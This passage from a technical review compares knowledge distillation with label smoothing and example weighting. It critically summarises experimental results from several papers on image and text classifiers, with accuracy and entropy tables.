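Sultan (2023), in *Knowledge Distillation ≈ Label Smoothing*, disputes the formal argument because the two losses have different effects despite sharing a form. Minimising KL(u ‖ q) always pushes the student towards higher entropy, because no distribution has more entropy than u. Minimising KL(p ‖ q) pushes the student towards the teacher's entropy, which can be higher or lower than the student would have reached alone.

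He tested this on four English text tasks: MRPC (whether two sentences are paraphrases), QNLI (whether a sentence answers a question), SST-2 (whether a film review is positive) and MNLI (whether one sentence entails, contradicts or is neutral towards another). The student was DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT, and the teacher was either BERT or another DistilBERT. Each cell gives the student's average entropy in nats and its accuracy on the test set, at T = 1:

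| Training | MRPC | QNLI | SST-2 | MNLI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hard labels | 0.112, 81.0% | 0.142, 88.5% | 0.110, 93.8% | 0.270, 81.3% |
| Label smoothing | 0.690, 80.3% | 0.675, 88.4% | 0.445, 95.0% | 0.810, 81.0% |
| BERT as teacher | 0.055, 82.0% | 0.121, 89.2% | 0.059, 94.6% | 0.189, 81.8% |
| DistilBERT as teacher | 0.074, 82.3% | 0.134, 89.0% | 0.098, 94.7% | 0.276, 82.2% |

Label smoothing made the student far less confident, while distillation made it more confident in seven cases out of eight. Whether distillation raises or lowers the student's confidence seems to depend on the teacher's confidence. BERT trained on hard labels has lower entropy than DistilBERT on every task, and so do its students. When Sultan instead trained BERT on DistilBERT's outputs, BERT's entropy rose on three of the four tasks, though far less than with label smoothing.

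A higher temperature didn't change the result. A search over values of T up to 64 selected 16, 64, 1 and 4 for the four students of BERT, and all four still had lower entropy than students trained on hard labels. This agrees with the calculation that a student's logits absorb the temperature.

The size of the contrast is partly due to the smoothing shares, which he chose by validation accuracy. For MRPC he chose 0.9, which gives the true class a target of only 0.55. A share of 0.1 would have raised the entropy much less. The accuracy figures are weaker evidence than the entropies because each comes from a single run. With MRPC's 1,725 test examples, the standard error is about 0.9 points, as large as most of the differences in accuracy.

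Sultan shows convincingly that distillation doesn't work by lowering confidence, at least on these tasks. Yuan and colleagues show that targets with no class-similarity information can produce similar gains in accuracy. Both can be true because the two papers address partly different questions. Three of the four text tasks have only two classes, so each example has just one wrong answer and the student can't learn similarities between wrong answers. Any information the teacher adds on those three tasks must be about which examples are hard.

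In later image experiments, *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (2025) replaced the teacher's output with the uniform distribution and kept the rest of the loss. These students, and students trained with label smoothing, were at least as accurate as distilled ones. Only the distilled students' predictions became more like the teacher's, and they picked up its particular mistakes too. This gives a developer worried about a teacher's errors a reason to try the uniform floor without the teacher.

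In language-model pretraining, *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) found that distillation from a teacher with 3.8 billion parameters helped most on tokens (words or pieces of words) that are hard to predict. Label smoothing should help most on easy tokens, where the model is overconfident. The paper says this difference definitively refutes the comparison of distillation to label smoothing, but it measured only the effect of distillation and derived the effect of smoothing from a formula.

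### When a floor is worth adding

Developers often turn to smoothing when data are scarce, since a small dataset is easier to memorise. The amount of data turns out to separate smoothing from distillation very clearly. Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, trained students on fractions of the data their teacher had seen, using the same architecture for both. These are the changes in accuracy on CIFAR-100:

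| Share of the data | Hard labels | Label smoothing | Distillation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 12.4% | +0.5 | +9.8 |
| 10% | 35.4% | +0.4 | +25.5 |
| 20% | 53.2% | +0.5 | +16.7 |
| 40% | 65.7% | +0.6 | +8.8 |
| 100% | 74.4% | +0.5 | +2.1 |

Smoothing's gain was about the same at every training-set size, and on CIFAR-10 it slightly reduced accuracy at every size below 100%. The comparison favours distillation, because the teacher had learned from images that the student never saw. But this is common in practice, and a uniform floor can't supply what the teacher learned from those images.

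With little data, a floor is more useful as protection against training for too long. In *Label Smoothing in Disguise?*, Sumit, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned students with 60 million to about 2 billion parameters on Bangla tasks, most with no more than 5,000 examples. They scored outputs by token-F1, which measures word overlap with a reference answer from 0 to 1. After ten passes through the data, students trained on hard labels scored 0.030 to 0.044 lower than they would have with early stopping. Distilled students lost only 0.005 to 0.025, and label smoothing without a teacher gave most of the same protection. With early stopping, distillation had no significant advantage over hard labels. A teacher that scored 0.29 lower than another produced students that scored at most 0.009 lower.

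These teachers had been fine-tuned on the same examples as their students, which may be why smoothing was enough. Yuan and colleagues also trained teacher and student on the same images, whereas Lanzillotta and colleagues found the largest gains from distillation when the teacher had been trained on far more data than the student. A teacher with no additional knowledge provides little beyond regularisation, which a uniform floor can provide without a teacher.

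A uniform floor is also reasonable when the classes are unrelated. If a wrong answer is equally likely to be any of the other classes, the targets contain no similarity information to lose. This might be true of product codes or arbitrary identifiers, but not of animals or car models. Where the teacher's outputs do reflect how the classes are related, a floor large enough to soften the targets much will lower the student's accuracy, as it did for image students in Frank and Davis's entropy-matched control.

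A small floor can still be useful alongside a good teacher because, unlike a temperature, it caps the loss from rare, extremely confident mistakes. A student that matches its floored targets gives the true class a probability of at least ε/K, so its loss on any example is at most log(K/ε), or 4.6 for ten classes and ε = 0.1.

You can set the floor by first fitting the calibration temperature τ on held-out data, then finding the ε that minimises the average of −log[(1 − ε) · p_y + ε/K] on the same examples, where p_y is the calibrated teacher's probability for the true class. This function has a single minimum, so a coarse search is enough. If the best ε is close to zero, the teacher doesn't need a floor. If it is 0.05 or more, the teacher is probably making some confident errors that no temperature can correct, and those examples are worth inspecting individually. A different ε may still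 produce a more accurate student, so it helps to train one student with the fitted floor and one without. A third student, trained on the true labels with ε = 0.1 and no teacher, shows whether the teacher adds anything beyond label smoothing.

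## Distilling from a teacher trained with label smoothing

In 2019, Müller and colleagues reported that label smoothing can make a network a worse teacher, even though it tends to make the network better calibrated and slightly more accurate. Their finding matters to anyone who distils from a model that someone else trained, because many standard training recipes include smoothing. Later studies disagree about how serious the problem is. Temperature explains much of the disagreement, but not all of it.

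### A better teacher with a worse student

Müller and colleagues noticed the effect while trying to reproduce the MNIST result of Hinton and colleagues. A teacher trained on hard labels with dropout had a test error of 0.67%, and its student had 0.74%. When they replaced dropout with label smoothing (ε = 0.1), the teacher's error fell to 0.59%, but the student's rose to 0.91%. This is weak evidence on its own, because the second student made only 17 more errors than the first on 10,000 test images, and the two teachers differed in dropout as well as smoothing.

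Their CIFAR-10 experiment was more thorough. The teacher was a 56-layer ResNet and the student was AlexNet, an older and less accurate network. They gave the student soft targets in three ways:

- labels smoothed directly, with no teacher
- the outputs of a teacher trained on hard labels, softened with temperatures from 1 to 16
- the outputs, at T = 1, of teachers trained with ε between 0.15 and 0.75

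To compare the targets fairly, they calculated how much probability each set put on the wrong classes. Smoothing kept improving the teacher up to ε = 0.6, but students of the smoothed teachers did no better, and sometimes worse, than students trained on smoothed labels without a teacher. Students of the unsmoothed teacher beat both groups.

### What smoothing does to the penultimate layer

Müller and colleagues explain the result by looking at the penultimate layer, the last one before the logits. This layer turns an image into a vector x, and the logit for class k is the product x · w_k, where w_k is a vector of weights that serves as a template for the class. The squared distance from x to the template is

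‖x − w_k‖² = ‖x‖² − 2 x · w_k + ‖w_k‖²

The first term is the same for every class, and the last is usually about the same, so a larger logit means that x lies closer to that template. Training with hard labels moves x towards the right template and away from the others, but doesn't require the others to be equally far away. Smoothed labels give every wrong class the same probability, so training with them adds that requirement.

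To see this in real networks, Müller and colleagues picked three classes at a time and projected the vectors onto the plane through their templates. The training images of each class formed a broad cluster with hard labels, but smoothing produced tight clusters at the corners of a regular triangle. In one ImageNet example, the classes were toy poodles, miniature poodles and tench, a fish. Some poodles lay closer to the tench than others did in the unsmoothed network, and smoothing almost removed this variation. Validation images still spread out, which helps explain how the network can stay well calibrated, but the student usually learns from the training images.

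Suppose two photographs show cats, one of which looks a little like a lynx and the other a little like a dog. An unsmoothed teacher might give them the logits (5, 3, 1, 0) and (5, 1, 3, 0) for cat, lynx, dog and a fourth class. A teacher that has perfectly fitted labels smoothed with ε = 0.1 gives both photographs (3.61, 0, 0, 0), and changing the temperature can't bring back the difference between them.

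They also estimated how much information the difference between two logits contains about which training image was the input. With 600 images of airplanes and dogs, the maximum is log 600, or about 6.4 nats. A value of log 2, about 0.7, means that the logits identify only the class. The estimate rose early in training and then fell, especially in the smoothed network, and late in training it was only slightly above log 2.

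The argument assumes that students need this information, and Lanzillotta and colleagues provide some support for that assumption. When their students had little data, distillation helped more at higher temperatures, which give more weight to the wrong classes, and less when hard labels replaced the teacher's soft targets.

### The case for smoothed teachers

Shen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Label Smoothing Truly Incompatible with Knowledge Distillation*, accept that smoothing erases information but dispute that this matters. A student can easily distinguish a poodle from a tench, so it doesn't need information about how similar they are. It does need to separate toy poodles from miniature poodles, and smoothing moves the centres of those two clusters further apart. Shen, Liu and colleagues also found that a smoothed teacher's average outputs still reflect which classes are similar.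 So smoothing may remove information about how one cat image differs from another while preserving the pattern that cats generally look more like lynxes than trucks.

They propose measuring the erased information by how much the true class's probability varies among images of the same class. Their code computes the standard deviation of this probability within each class and averages it over all classes. For a 50-layer ResNet on ImageNet, smoothing reduced this average from 0.322 to 0.311. CutMix, which pastes part of one training image onto another, reduced it about twice as much.

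The measure doesn't really test the argument of Müller and colleagues. It uses validation images rather than training images, and it leaves out the probabilities of the wrong classes, which carry the similarity information. It also depends on the scale of the probabilities. If smoothing only multiplied the true class's probability by 0.9, the standard deviation would fall by 10%, more than the observed 3.5% drop.

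Their distillation results are stronger evidence. All the students below learned only from the teacher's outputs, at T = 1. Each cell gives the figure for the unsmoothed teacher first, then the smoothed one.

| Dataset | ResNet-50 teacher | ResNet-18 student | ResNet-50 student |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet | 76.1%, 76.1% | 71.4%, 71.8% | 76.3%, 77.1% |
| CUB (200 bird species) | 79.9%, 81.5% | 77.1%, 78.4% | 80.9%, 82.4% |
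| iMaterialist (about 30% wrong labels) | 66.2%, 66.8% | 65.3%, 65.4% | 67.4%, 67.5% |
| iNaturalist 2019 (uneven class sizes) | 73.7%, 72.9% | 67.8%, 67.2% | 74.1%, 72.8% |

Smoothing helped the students on the first three datasets. On iNaturalist, where some classes have far more images than others, it made both the teacher and the students less accurate. In German-to-English translation, the smoothed teacher produced a student with a higher BLEU score. Shen and colleagues conclude that the teacher's accuracy matters most, whether or not it was smoothed. That fits the bird results, but on ImageNet the ResNet-50 student gained 0.7 points from a teacher that was only 0.07 points more accurate.

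A simpler explanation for that gain is that the student got the benefit of label smoothing through its teacher. Shen and colleagues also trained a ResNet-50 directly on smoothed labels for 160 passes, and it reached 77.1%, the same as the smoothed teacher's student after 200 passes. The smaller ResNet-18 does seem to have gained more from the teacher than from label smoothing alone. It scored 69.8% when trained directly on smoothed labels and 71.8% with the smoothed teacher, although it trained for longer with the teacher.

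*Solvable Model for Inheriting the Regularization through Knowledge Distillation* (Saglietti and Zdeborová, 2020) reports the same result for a simpler, mathematical model. The data form two overlapping Gaussian clusters, and the teacher and student are both linear classifiers, but the student can use only half of the inputs. A student that learned from a smoothed teacher had practically the same test error as one trained directly on the smoothed labels, so the benefit of smoothing passed to the student in full. But with only two classes there is just one wrong answer, so the model can't show whether smoothing harms the student by removing information about which classes are similar.

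This also makes the CIFAR-10 result less surprising. Smoothing slightly lowered AlexNet's accuracy when Müller and colleagues applied it directly, so a teacher that passed on only the effect of smoothing wouldn't have helped.

### Accuracy at different temperatures

Chandrasegaran, Tran and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Label Smoothing and Knowledge Distillation Compatibility*, argue that both sides are right, but at different temperatures. They trained ResNet-50 teachers with and without smoothing (ε = 0.1) and distilled them at four temperatures, using the T² factor and no true labels:

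| Student and dataset | Teacher | T = 1 | T = 2 | T = 3 | T = 64 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | Unsmoothed | 71.5% | 71.3% | 69.6% | 66.2% |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | Smoothed | 71.6% | 68.4% | 66.6% | 65.5% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | Unsmoothed | 76.5% | 76.2% | 75.4% | 74.3% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | Smoothed | 77.0% | 76.1% | 75.8% | 74.6% |
| ResNet-18, CUB | Unsmoothed | 80.2% | 80.8% | 80.8% | 73.6% |
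| ResNet-18, CUB | Smoothed | 80.9% | 80.4% | 78.2% | 67.2% |
| ResNet-50, CUB | Unsmoothed | 82.9% | 82.5% | 82.1% | 79.8% |
| ResNet-50, CUB | Smoothed | 83.7% | 83.4% | 82.1% | 77.2% |
| MobileNetV2, CUB | Unsmoothed | 81.1% | 81.9% | 81.3% | 75.4% |
| MobileNetV2, CUB | Smoothed | 81.7% | 80.6% | 79.0% | 70.4% |

With a smoothed teacher, T = 1 was best in every case, and accuracy fell as the temperature rose. The largest drop between T = 1 and T = 3 was in EfficientNet-B0, a small network whose ImageNet accuracy fell from 69.9% to 58.2%. With an unsmoothed teacher, it lost only 0.3 points. The exact sizes of the drops are a little uncertain, because the paper's appendix gives 67.7% instead of 66.6% for the ResNet-18 student on ImageNet at T = 3.

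Raising the temperature hurt the student more when the teacher was trained with more smoothing. From T = 1 to T = 3, MobileNetV2 gained 0.1 points with an unsmoothed teacher, but lost 2.8 with ε = 0.1 and 4.5 with ε = 0.2.

Chandrasegaran and colleagues therefore recommend using a smoothed teacher at T = 1. With each teacher at its best temperature, the smoothed teacher does about as well as the unsmoothed one for ResNet-18 and MobileNetV2, and 0.5 to 1.1 points better for ResNet-50 and EfficientNet-B0. On these results, a developer who already has a smoothed teacher has little reason to retrain it.

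The English-to-German translation results fit the argument less well. Raising T from 1 to 3 lowered the student's BLEU score from 25.1 to 22.1 with a smoothed teacher and from 24.9 to 22.0 with an unsmoothed one. Because the drop was nearly the same in both cases, it isn't evidence of a problem specific to smoothing.

### Is "systematic diffusion" the cause?

The paper's explanation is that a higher temperature moves the student's penultimate-layer vectors towards similar classes, which cancels the extra separation that smoothing created. Chandrasegaran and colleagues call this systematic diffusion. To measure it, they take the average vector c of each class and calculate the relative distance between classes π and k:

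d(π, k) = ‖c_π − c_k‖² / Σⱼ ‖c_π − c_j‖²

The sum covers four classes similar to π and twenty dissimilar ones. The diffusion index is the average percentage change in d when T rises from 1 to 3. It should be negative for similar classes and positive for dissimilar ones.

For five breeds of retriever and five kinds of snake, the index almost always had the predicted signs. On validation images, the distance to similar classes shrank by an average of 0.8% in the ResNet-50 student, 3.0% in ResNet-18 and 7.4% in EfficientNet-B0. ImageNet accuracy fell more in the students with larger shifts, by 1.2, 5.0 and 11.7 points respectively.

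But this doesn't show which caused the other. A student that gets worse at telling retrievers apart will probably have retriever clusters that lie closer together, whatever made it worse. The paper reports the index only for students of smoothed teachers, and its pictures show some of the same drift with an unsmoothed teacher.

The proposed mechanism also doesn't account for the combined probability of dissimilar classes. Chandrasegaran and colleagues argue that raising T brings a similar class's probability closer to the top one, while the probabilities of dissimilar classes stay negligible. In their ImageNet teacher's average output for standard poodles, miniature poodle was at least 100 times as probable as each of 976 other classes. At T = 3, a ratio of 100 shrinks to 100^(1/3), or about 4.6. Hundreds of classes at that ratio would together have far more probability than miniature poodle.

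The targets may simply have been too flat. A smoothed teacher's logits lie closer together, so the same T flattens its outputs more. On the CUB training images at T = 3, the average entropy of the targets was 4.16 nats for the unsmoothed teacher and 5.12 for the smoothed one, out of a maximum of 5.30. The unsmoothed teacher needed T = 5.6 to reach 5.12. Chandrasegaran and colleagues ran that comparison too:

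| Student on CUB | Smoothed, T = 3 | Unsmoothed, T = 3 | Unsmoothed, T = 5.6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-18 | 78.2% | 80.8% | 78.7% |
| MobileNetV2 | 79.0% | 81.3% | 79.3% |

Matching the entropy closes about four fifths of the gap, so softness explains most of the difference at this temperature. They emphasise the remaining half point or less, which they rightly take as evidence that softness can't fully explain the results. They make the same argument at T = 64, where both teachers have an entropy of 5.298 and the gaps are much larger. This comparison is less informative, because both entropies are so close to the maximum that logits of very different scales can give the same value to three decimal places.

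The temperature account also doesn't fully settle the original dispute. It fits the MNIST result, because that student matched its teacher's logits directly, which is equivalent to using a very high temperature. But in the CIFAR-10 experiment, Müller and colleagues distilled the smoothed teachers at T = 1, where the account predicts no problem. Those teachers were trained with more smoothing than the usual 0.1 and fitted the training set almost perfectly, so their outputs may have been little more than smoothed labels.

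### Why high temperatures worked in 2026

Frank and Davis trained their teachers with ε = 0.1, yet their students usually did best at temperatures of 10 or more. This suggests that the T = 1 rule doesn't hold for every smoothed teacher.

Pretraining could explain the difference. The pretrained teachers had learned relationships between many of the classes from ImageNet, and 20 or 40 passes over the new dataset with smoothed labels may have been too few to erase much of that knowledge. This fits the same study's findings that longer fine-tuning favours lower temperatures and that T = 1 is often best for teachers trained from scratch, as the ImageNet teachers of Chandrasegaran and colleagues were.

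The bird results suggest that pretraining isn't enough by itself. Shen and colleagues started their CUB teachers from ImageNet weights and trained them for 200 passes, five to ten times as many as in the 2026 study. Chandrasegaran and colleagues largely followed the same procedure. With this procedure, T = 1 was again the best temperature for smoothed teachers. The length of fine-tuning may therefore matter more than whether the teacher was pretrained. The choice of classes could also contribute, because many CUB species are more specific than ImageNet's bird classes, and Frank and Davis found that low temperatures work better in such cases.

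Some of the disagreement may come from how the students were trained. Chandrasegaran and colleagues trained their image students with SGD for 200 epochs, using batches of 256. Frank and Davis mostly used AdamW for 512 or 1,024 epochs, with batches of 64. Frank and Davis also found that low temperatures work better in shorter SGD runs, especially with large batches, so flat targets might have done less harm if Chandrasegaran and colleagues had trained their students for longer.

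The 2026 results don't show that smoothing is harmless, because Frank and Davis report no unsmoothed teachers for comparison, and those might have produced even better students. None of these studies ran a direct test, which would start two teachers from the same pretrained weights, fine-tune one with smoothing and one without, and distil both at several temperatures after 20, 40 and 200 passes. Until then, T = 1 is a sensible starting point for a smoothed teacher that was trained from scratch or fine-tuned for a long time, but T = 10 is also worth trying for one that was only lightly fine-tuned.

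### Recognising the problem

Standard checks on the teacher won't reveal erased information, since a smoothed teacher often has good accuracy and a low ECE. A high training loss for the student isn't a reliable sign either, because a smoothed teacher's targets have more entropy at T = 1, which raises the lowest possible loss. Shen and colleagues found that smoothed teachers led to higher training losses even when the students were more accurate.

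If the training recipe is unknown, the teacher's confidence on its own training images can show whether it was trained with label smoothing. With 100 classes and ε = 0.1, a smoothed teacher's confidence should cluster around 0.90, and its top logit should be about 6.8 above the others. A teacher that has memorised hard labels will have confidences close to 1.

The next step is to measure how much class-similarity information remains. Frank and Davis remove the top class, rescale the remaining probabilities to sum to 1, and divide their entropy by its maximum. The result is 0.48 for the logits (5, 3, 1, 0) and 0.997 for (3.6, 0.2, 0.1, 0). Values near 1 on most training images mean the teacher barely distinguishes the wrong classes from one another. There is no established cutoff, so it helps to compare the teacher with an earlier checkpoint or a similar model trained on hard labels.

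That average can miss the loss of information that Müller and colleagues describe, because a teacher could give every cat the same moderately high probability of being a lynx. One way to check for this is to subtract the truck logit from the lynx logit for each training image of a cat, then calculate the standard deviation of the differences. If it is close to zero, the teacher's outputs contain almost no information about which cats look most like lynxes.

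The most direct test of a label-smoothed teacher is to train three students: one distilled at T = 1, one distilled at T = 4, and one trained on smoothed labels without a teacher. If the student at T = 4 is clearly less accurate than the one at T = 1, the teacher's outputs are probably too flat or contain too little information about class similarity for the higher temperature. If the student at T = 1 is also no better than the one without a teacher, it makes sense to try an earlier checkpoint or a different teacher.

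## Testing how much of the benefit is example weighting

Soft targets also act as example weights, because the gradient towards the label shrinks when the teacher gives the true class a low probability. Distillation might therefore help mainly by giving less weight to doubtful examples. If so, training on ordinary labels with a weight on each example would give much of the benefit, and the teacher's probabilities on the wrong classes would hardly matter. Several studies have tried to separate the two effects by removing one part of the teacher's output at a time.

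### Deriving the weight

Tang and colleagues start from the hard-label gradient, q_k − y_k. The gradient of the distillation loss, written without the factor T², is

(1 − λ) · (q_k − y_k) + (λ/T) · (q_k(T) − p_k(T))

Dividing the second gradient by the first gives the rescaling factor:

ω_k = (1 − λ) + (λ/T) · (q_k(T) − p_k(T)) / (q_k − y_k)

Let p_y and q_y be the teacher's and student's probabilities for the true class. For that class the denominator is q_y − 1, and swapping the signs gives

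ω_y = (1 − λ) + (λ/T) · (p_y(T) − q_y(T)) / (1 − q_y)

For a given student, the factor rises with the teacher's probability for the true class. Restoring T² changes λ/T to λT.

The wrong classes taken together get the same factor as the true class. Both gradients sum to zero across classes, so the total gradient on the wrong classes is the negative of the true class's gradient. Individual wrong classes can have different factors. For the half-trained student in the running example, with T = 1 and λ = 1, the factor is 0.70 for cat, 0.41 for lynx and 0.92 for dog and truck. The shared 0.70 is the example's weight, and the differences from it come from class similarity.

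With λ = 0.9, the weight changes with the teacher's probability for cat as follows:

| Teacher's probability for cat | Student's probability for cat | Factor ω_y |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.862 | 0.534 | 0.73 |
| 0.600 | 0.534 | 0.23 |
| 0.400 | 0.534 | −0.16 |

In the last row the factor is negative, so training moves the student away from the correct label, which an ordinary example weight can't do. Tang and colleagues exclude this case from their formal result by assuming that the teacher is, apart from random noise, more confident in the true class than the student is. The factor also changes during training. At λ = 1 it falls to zero once the student reaches the teacher's 0.862, whereas training on a hard label with a fixed weight keeps pushing the student towards 100%.

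With only two classes, the wrong class has the same factor as the true one, so rescaling is all the teacher can do. Distillation does work on two-class tasks, and *Towards the Fundamental Limits of Knowledge Transfer over Finite Domains* (2023) notes that this is evidence against class similarity as the whole explanation. With more classes, measuring how much each effect contributes requires an experiment.

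### Weights alone and permuted probabilities

In *Born-Again Neural Networks*, Furlanello, Lipton and colleagues (2018) trained students with the same architecture as their teachers. Both were DenseNets, image networks in which each layer receives the outputs of earlier ones. The students usually outperformed their teachers, so compression can't be the only reason to distil.

They then ran two controls on CIFAR-100. The first kept the hard labels and multiplied each example's loss by the teacher's highest probability on it, divided by the total for the batch. This gives the student the teacher's confidence and nothing else. The second used the teacher's outputs but randomly permuted every probability except the highest, which destroys the information about which classes are similar. These are the test errors:

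| Network | Teacher | Full distillation | Weights only | Permuted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DenseNet-112-33 | 18.25% | 16.95% | 17.84% | 17.84% |
| DenseNet-90-60 | 17.69% | 16.69% | 17.42% | 17.43% |
| DenseNet-80-80 | 17.16% | 16.36% | 17.16% | 16.84% |
| DenseNet-80-120 | 16.87% | 16.00% | 17.12% | 16.34% |

The teachers learned from hard labels, so their errors serve as the baseline. On average, full distillation cut the error by 0.99 points, while using permuted teacher outputs cut it by 0.38 and using example weights alone cut it by 0.11. For the first network, each of these two controls kept about a third of full distillation's gain. For the two largest networks, example weights alone either did not help or raised the student's error.

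Differences this small could easily come from the random seed. A second DenseNet-112-33 student, trained identically except for the seed, had an error of 17.61%, compared with 16.95% for the first. If Furlanello and colleagues had used the second run in their comparison, full distillation would have beaten the controls by 0.23 points rather than 0.89. The other three networks varied much less between seeds, by 0.07 to 0.13 points.

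The weights-only control is also a weak test of the weighting in the derivation. Furlanello and colleagues observe that teachers generally reach 100% accuracy on CIFAR's training images, where their confidence is usually close to 1. If nearly all the weights lie between 0.95 and 1, they can't change training much. The weights also vary less than the factor they stand in for. When the teacher's probability for cat drops from 0.862 to 0.6, the control's weight drops by about 30%, but the factor at λ = 1 drops by 80%, from 0.70 to 0.14.

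Tang and colleagues object that the control uses the teacher's highest probability instead of its probability for the true class. If the photograph in the running example shows a lynx, the control gives it a weight of 0.862, although the teacher gives lynx a probability of only 0.117. The examples that the teacher gets wrong most confidently therefore keep almost their full weight. This matters little on CIFAR's training images, where the teacher is nearly always right, but it would matter on noisy data.

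The permuted control preserves the weighting better. As long as the teacher's top class is correct, p_y doesn't change, so neither does ω_y. The student loses the identity of the similar classes and gets arbitrary ones instead.

### Shuffling the weights

If confidence weights help because they identify doubtful examples, giving the same weights to the wrong examples should remove the benefit. Gu, Wu and Tresp (2020), in *Introspective Learning by Distilling Knowledge from Online Self-explanation*, tested this on CIFAR-10. Their teacher had ten convolutional layers and an accuracy of 90.04%, and their students had eight and six layers. They repeated the two earlier controls and added two more, one that shuffled the weights within each batch and one that drew them at random between 0.5 and 1. The accuracies are averages of five runs:

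| Training | Eight-layer student | Six-layer student |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hard labels | 86.86% | 85.18% |
| Teacher's confidence as weight | 87.03% | 85.65% |
| The same weights, shuffled | 87.41% | 85.74% |
| Random weights | 87.22% | 85.25% |
| Permuted wrong-class probabilities | 87.73% | 86.30% |
| Full distillation | 88.48% | 86.55% |

The shuffled weights did at least as well as the correctly matched ones. The standard deviations between runs were 0.2 to 0.4 points, so shuffling probably didn't improve anything, but there is no sign that matching weights to examples helped. Gu and colleagues suggest that uneven weights may help optimisation escape saddle points, where the gradient is close to zero. They also found that the results with random weights were very sensitive to the lower limit.

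Gu and colleagues tested the teacher's confidence only as a multiplier on a hard label, so their conclusion that it isn't an effective part of distillation is too strong. The permuted targets, which recovered 54% and 82% of the gain from full distillation, still contain the teacher's confidence on each example. Testing whether that confidence matters within a soft target would require shuffling it between examples there as well.

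A second experiment in the same paper uses no teacher, fixes the confidence and varies only the similarity. Each target gives the true class 0.9 and divides the rest according to how similar the network's saliency maps for the classes are (these maps show which pixels affect each logit). A 14-layer ResNet reached 91.21% on CIFAR-10 with these targets and 90.91% with the wrong-class values permuted. An 8-layer ResNet reached 88.70% and 88.22%. Because the true class's target is the same for every example, the extra 0.3 to 0.5 points can't come from weighting doubtful examples differently, as a teacher's targets do.

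### Confidence and similarity in separate targets

Tang and colleagues built a separate artificial target for each kind of information. The confidence-only target keeps the teacher's probability for the true class and divides the remainder equally among the other classes, which turns the running example's output into (0.862, 0.046, 0.046, 0.046). The similarity-only target depends only on the true class, so every cat photograph gets the same one. It gives more probability to classes whose weight vectors, or templates, in the teacher's last layer resemble the true class's.

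On CIFAR-100, a 56-layer ResNet taught a 20-layer one. On ImageNet, a 152-layer ResNet taught a 50-layer one. Each accuracy is an average of four runs:

| Training | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hard labels | 72.51% | 76.34% |
| Label smoothing | 73.87% | 76.83% |
| Similarity only | 74.30% | 76.95% |
| True-class confidence only | 75.08% | 77.00% |
| Average of the two targets | 75.24% | 77.17% |
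| Full distillation | 75.94% | 77.49% |

The confidence-only student kept 75% of the gain from full distillation on CIFAR-100 and 57% on ImageNet, but label smoothing alone, which uses no teacher, kept about 40% on both. Subtracting label smoothing's gain from the confidence-only student's gives a fairer estimate of what the teacher's confidence adds, which is 1.21 points on CIFAR-100 and only 0.17 on ImageNet. By the same calculation, class similarity adds 0.43 and 0.12 points.

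The similarity-only figures probably understate the value of the teacher's wrong-class probabilities, because a cat that looks like a lynx gets the same target as one that looks like a dog. Subtracting the confidence-only score from the full score avoids this problem and gives 0.86 points on CIFAR-100 and 0.49 on ImageNet. So the teacher's confidence mattered somewhat more than its wrong-class probabilities on CIFAR-100, but less on ImageNet.

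Their artificial data let them control how similar the classes were. They made 50 classes in ten groups, trained on 500,000 examples, and varied the cosine similarity between the vectors that define the classes within a group, where 0 means unrelated:

| Training | Similarity 0 | Similarity 0.3 | Similarity 0.4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hard labels | 38.45% | 42.81% | 47.10% |
| Similarity only | 51.90% | 53.69% | 57.20% |
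| True-class confidence only | 57.05% | 56.99% | 56.25% |
| Full distillation | 55.97% | 56.95% | 57.70% |

With unrelated classes, confidence alone beat full distillation by about a point, presumably because the teacher's wrong-class probabilities were only noise. At a similarity of 0.4, full distillation did better. The similarity-only target gained 13.45 points even when there was no similarity to learn, so that gain must come from softening itself. Adding the teacher's confidence gained another 5.15 points, far more than on either image dataset. Many of these artificial examples lie close to a boundary between classes, so the teacher's confidence probably varies a lot between them.

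The same tests help explain why a smoothed teacher can be worse for distillation. When Tang and colleagues trained the CIFAR-100 teacher with label smoothing (ε = 0.1), its confidence varied less across examples. The confidence-only student lost 0.68 points and the similarity-only student lost 0.39, so the harm extends beyond class-similarity information.

### Decoupled distillation: two weights in opposite directions

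The derivation gives each example one overall weight, but Zhao, Cui and colleagues (2022), in *Decoupled Knowledge Distillation*, show that the loss contains a second. They split the KL divergence between teacher and student exactly in two:

KL(p ‖ q) = KL(b_p ‖ b_q) + (1 − p_y) · KL(p̂ ‖ q̂)

Here b_p is the pair (p_y, 1 − p_y), the teacher's probabilities for the true class and for all the wrong classes combined, and p̂ is the teacher's distribution over the wrong classes, rescaled to sum to 1. The student's b_q and q̂ are defined the same way. The first term is the true-class part, and the second is the wrong-class part, weighted by 1 − p_y.

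In the running example at T = 1, the two divergences are 0.244 and 0.380. The weight on the second is 0.138, so it contributes 0.052 to a total of 0.296. If the teacher were 99% confident, the weight would be 0.01. As the teacher becomes more confident, the example's pull towards the label grows, but the class-similarity information gets less weight.

Taking the gradient of each part connects this split to the rescaling factor:

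| Gradient at T = 1 | Cat | Lynx | Dog | Truck |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hard label | −0.466 | 0.197 | 0.197 | 0.072 |
| True-class part | −0.327 | 0.138 | 0.138 | 0.051 |
| Wrong-class part, with its weight | 0 | −0.058 | 0.043 | 0.016 |
| Full soft target | −0.327 | 0.080 | 0.181 | 0.067 |

Every entry in the second row is 0.70 times the entry above it. At T = 1, the true-class part is a hard label with the weight ω_y for λ = 1, so training with that part alone is the most direct test of whether implicit weighting helps.

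Zhao and colleagues ran it on CIFAR-100, adding each part to the ordinary hard-label loss. These results are for T = 4:

| Teacher and student | Hard labels | True-class part | Wrong-class part | Both, as in standard distillation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet32×4 to ResNet8×4 | 72.50% | 68.63% | 74.26% | 73.63% |
| ResNet32×4 to ShuffleNet | 70.50% | 70.52% | 74.91% | 74.29% |
| WRN-40-2 to WRN-16-2 | 73.26% | 70.96% | 74.76% | 74.96% |
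| WRN-40-2 to ShuffleNet | 70.50% | 70.62% | 75.12% | 74.92% |

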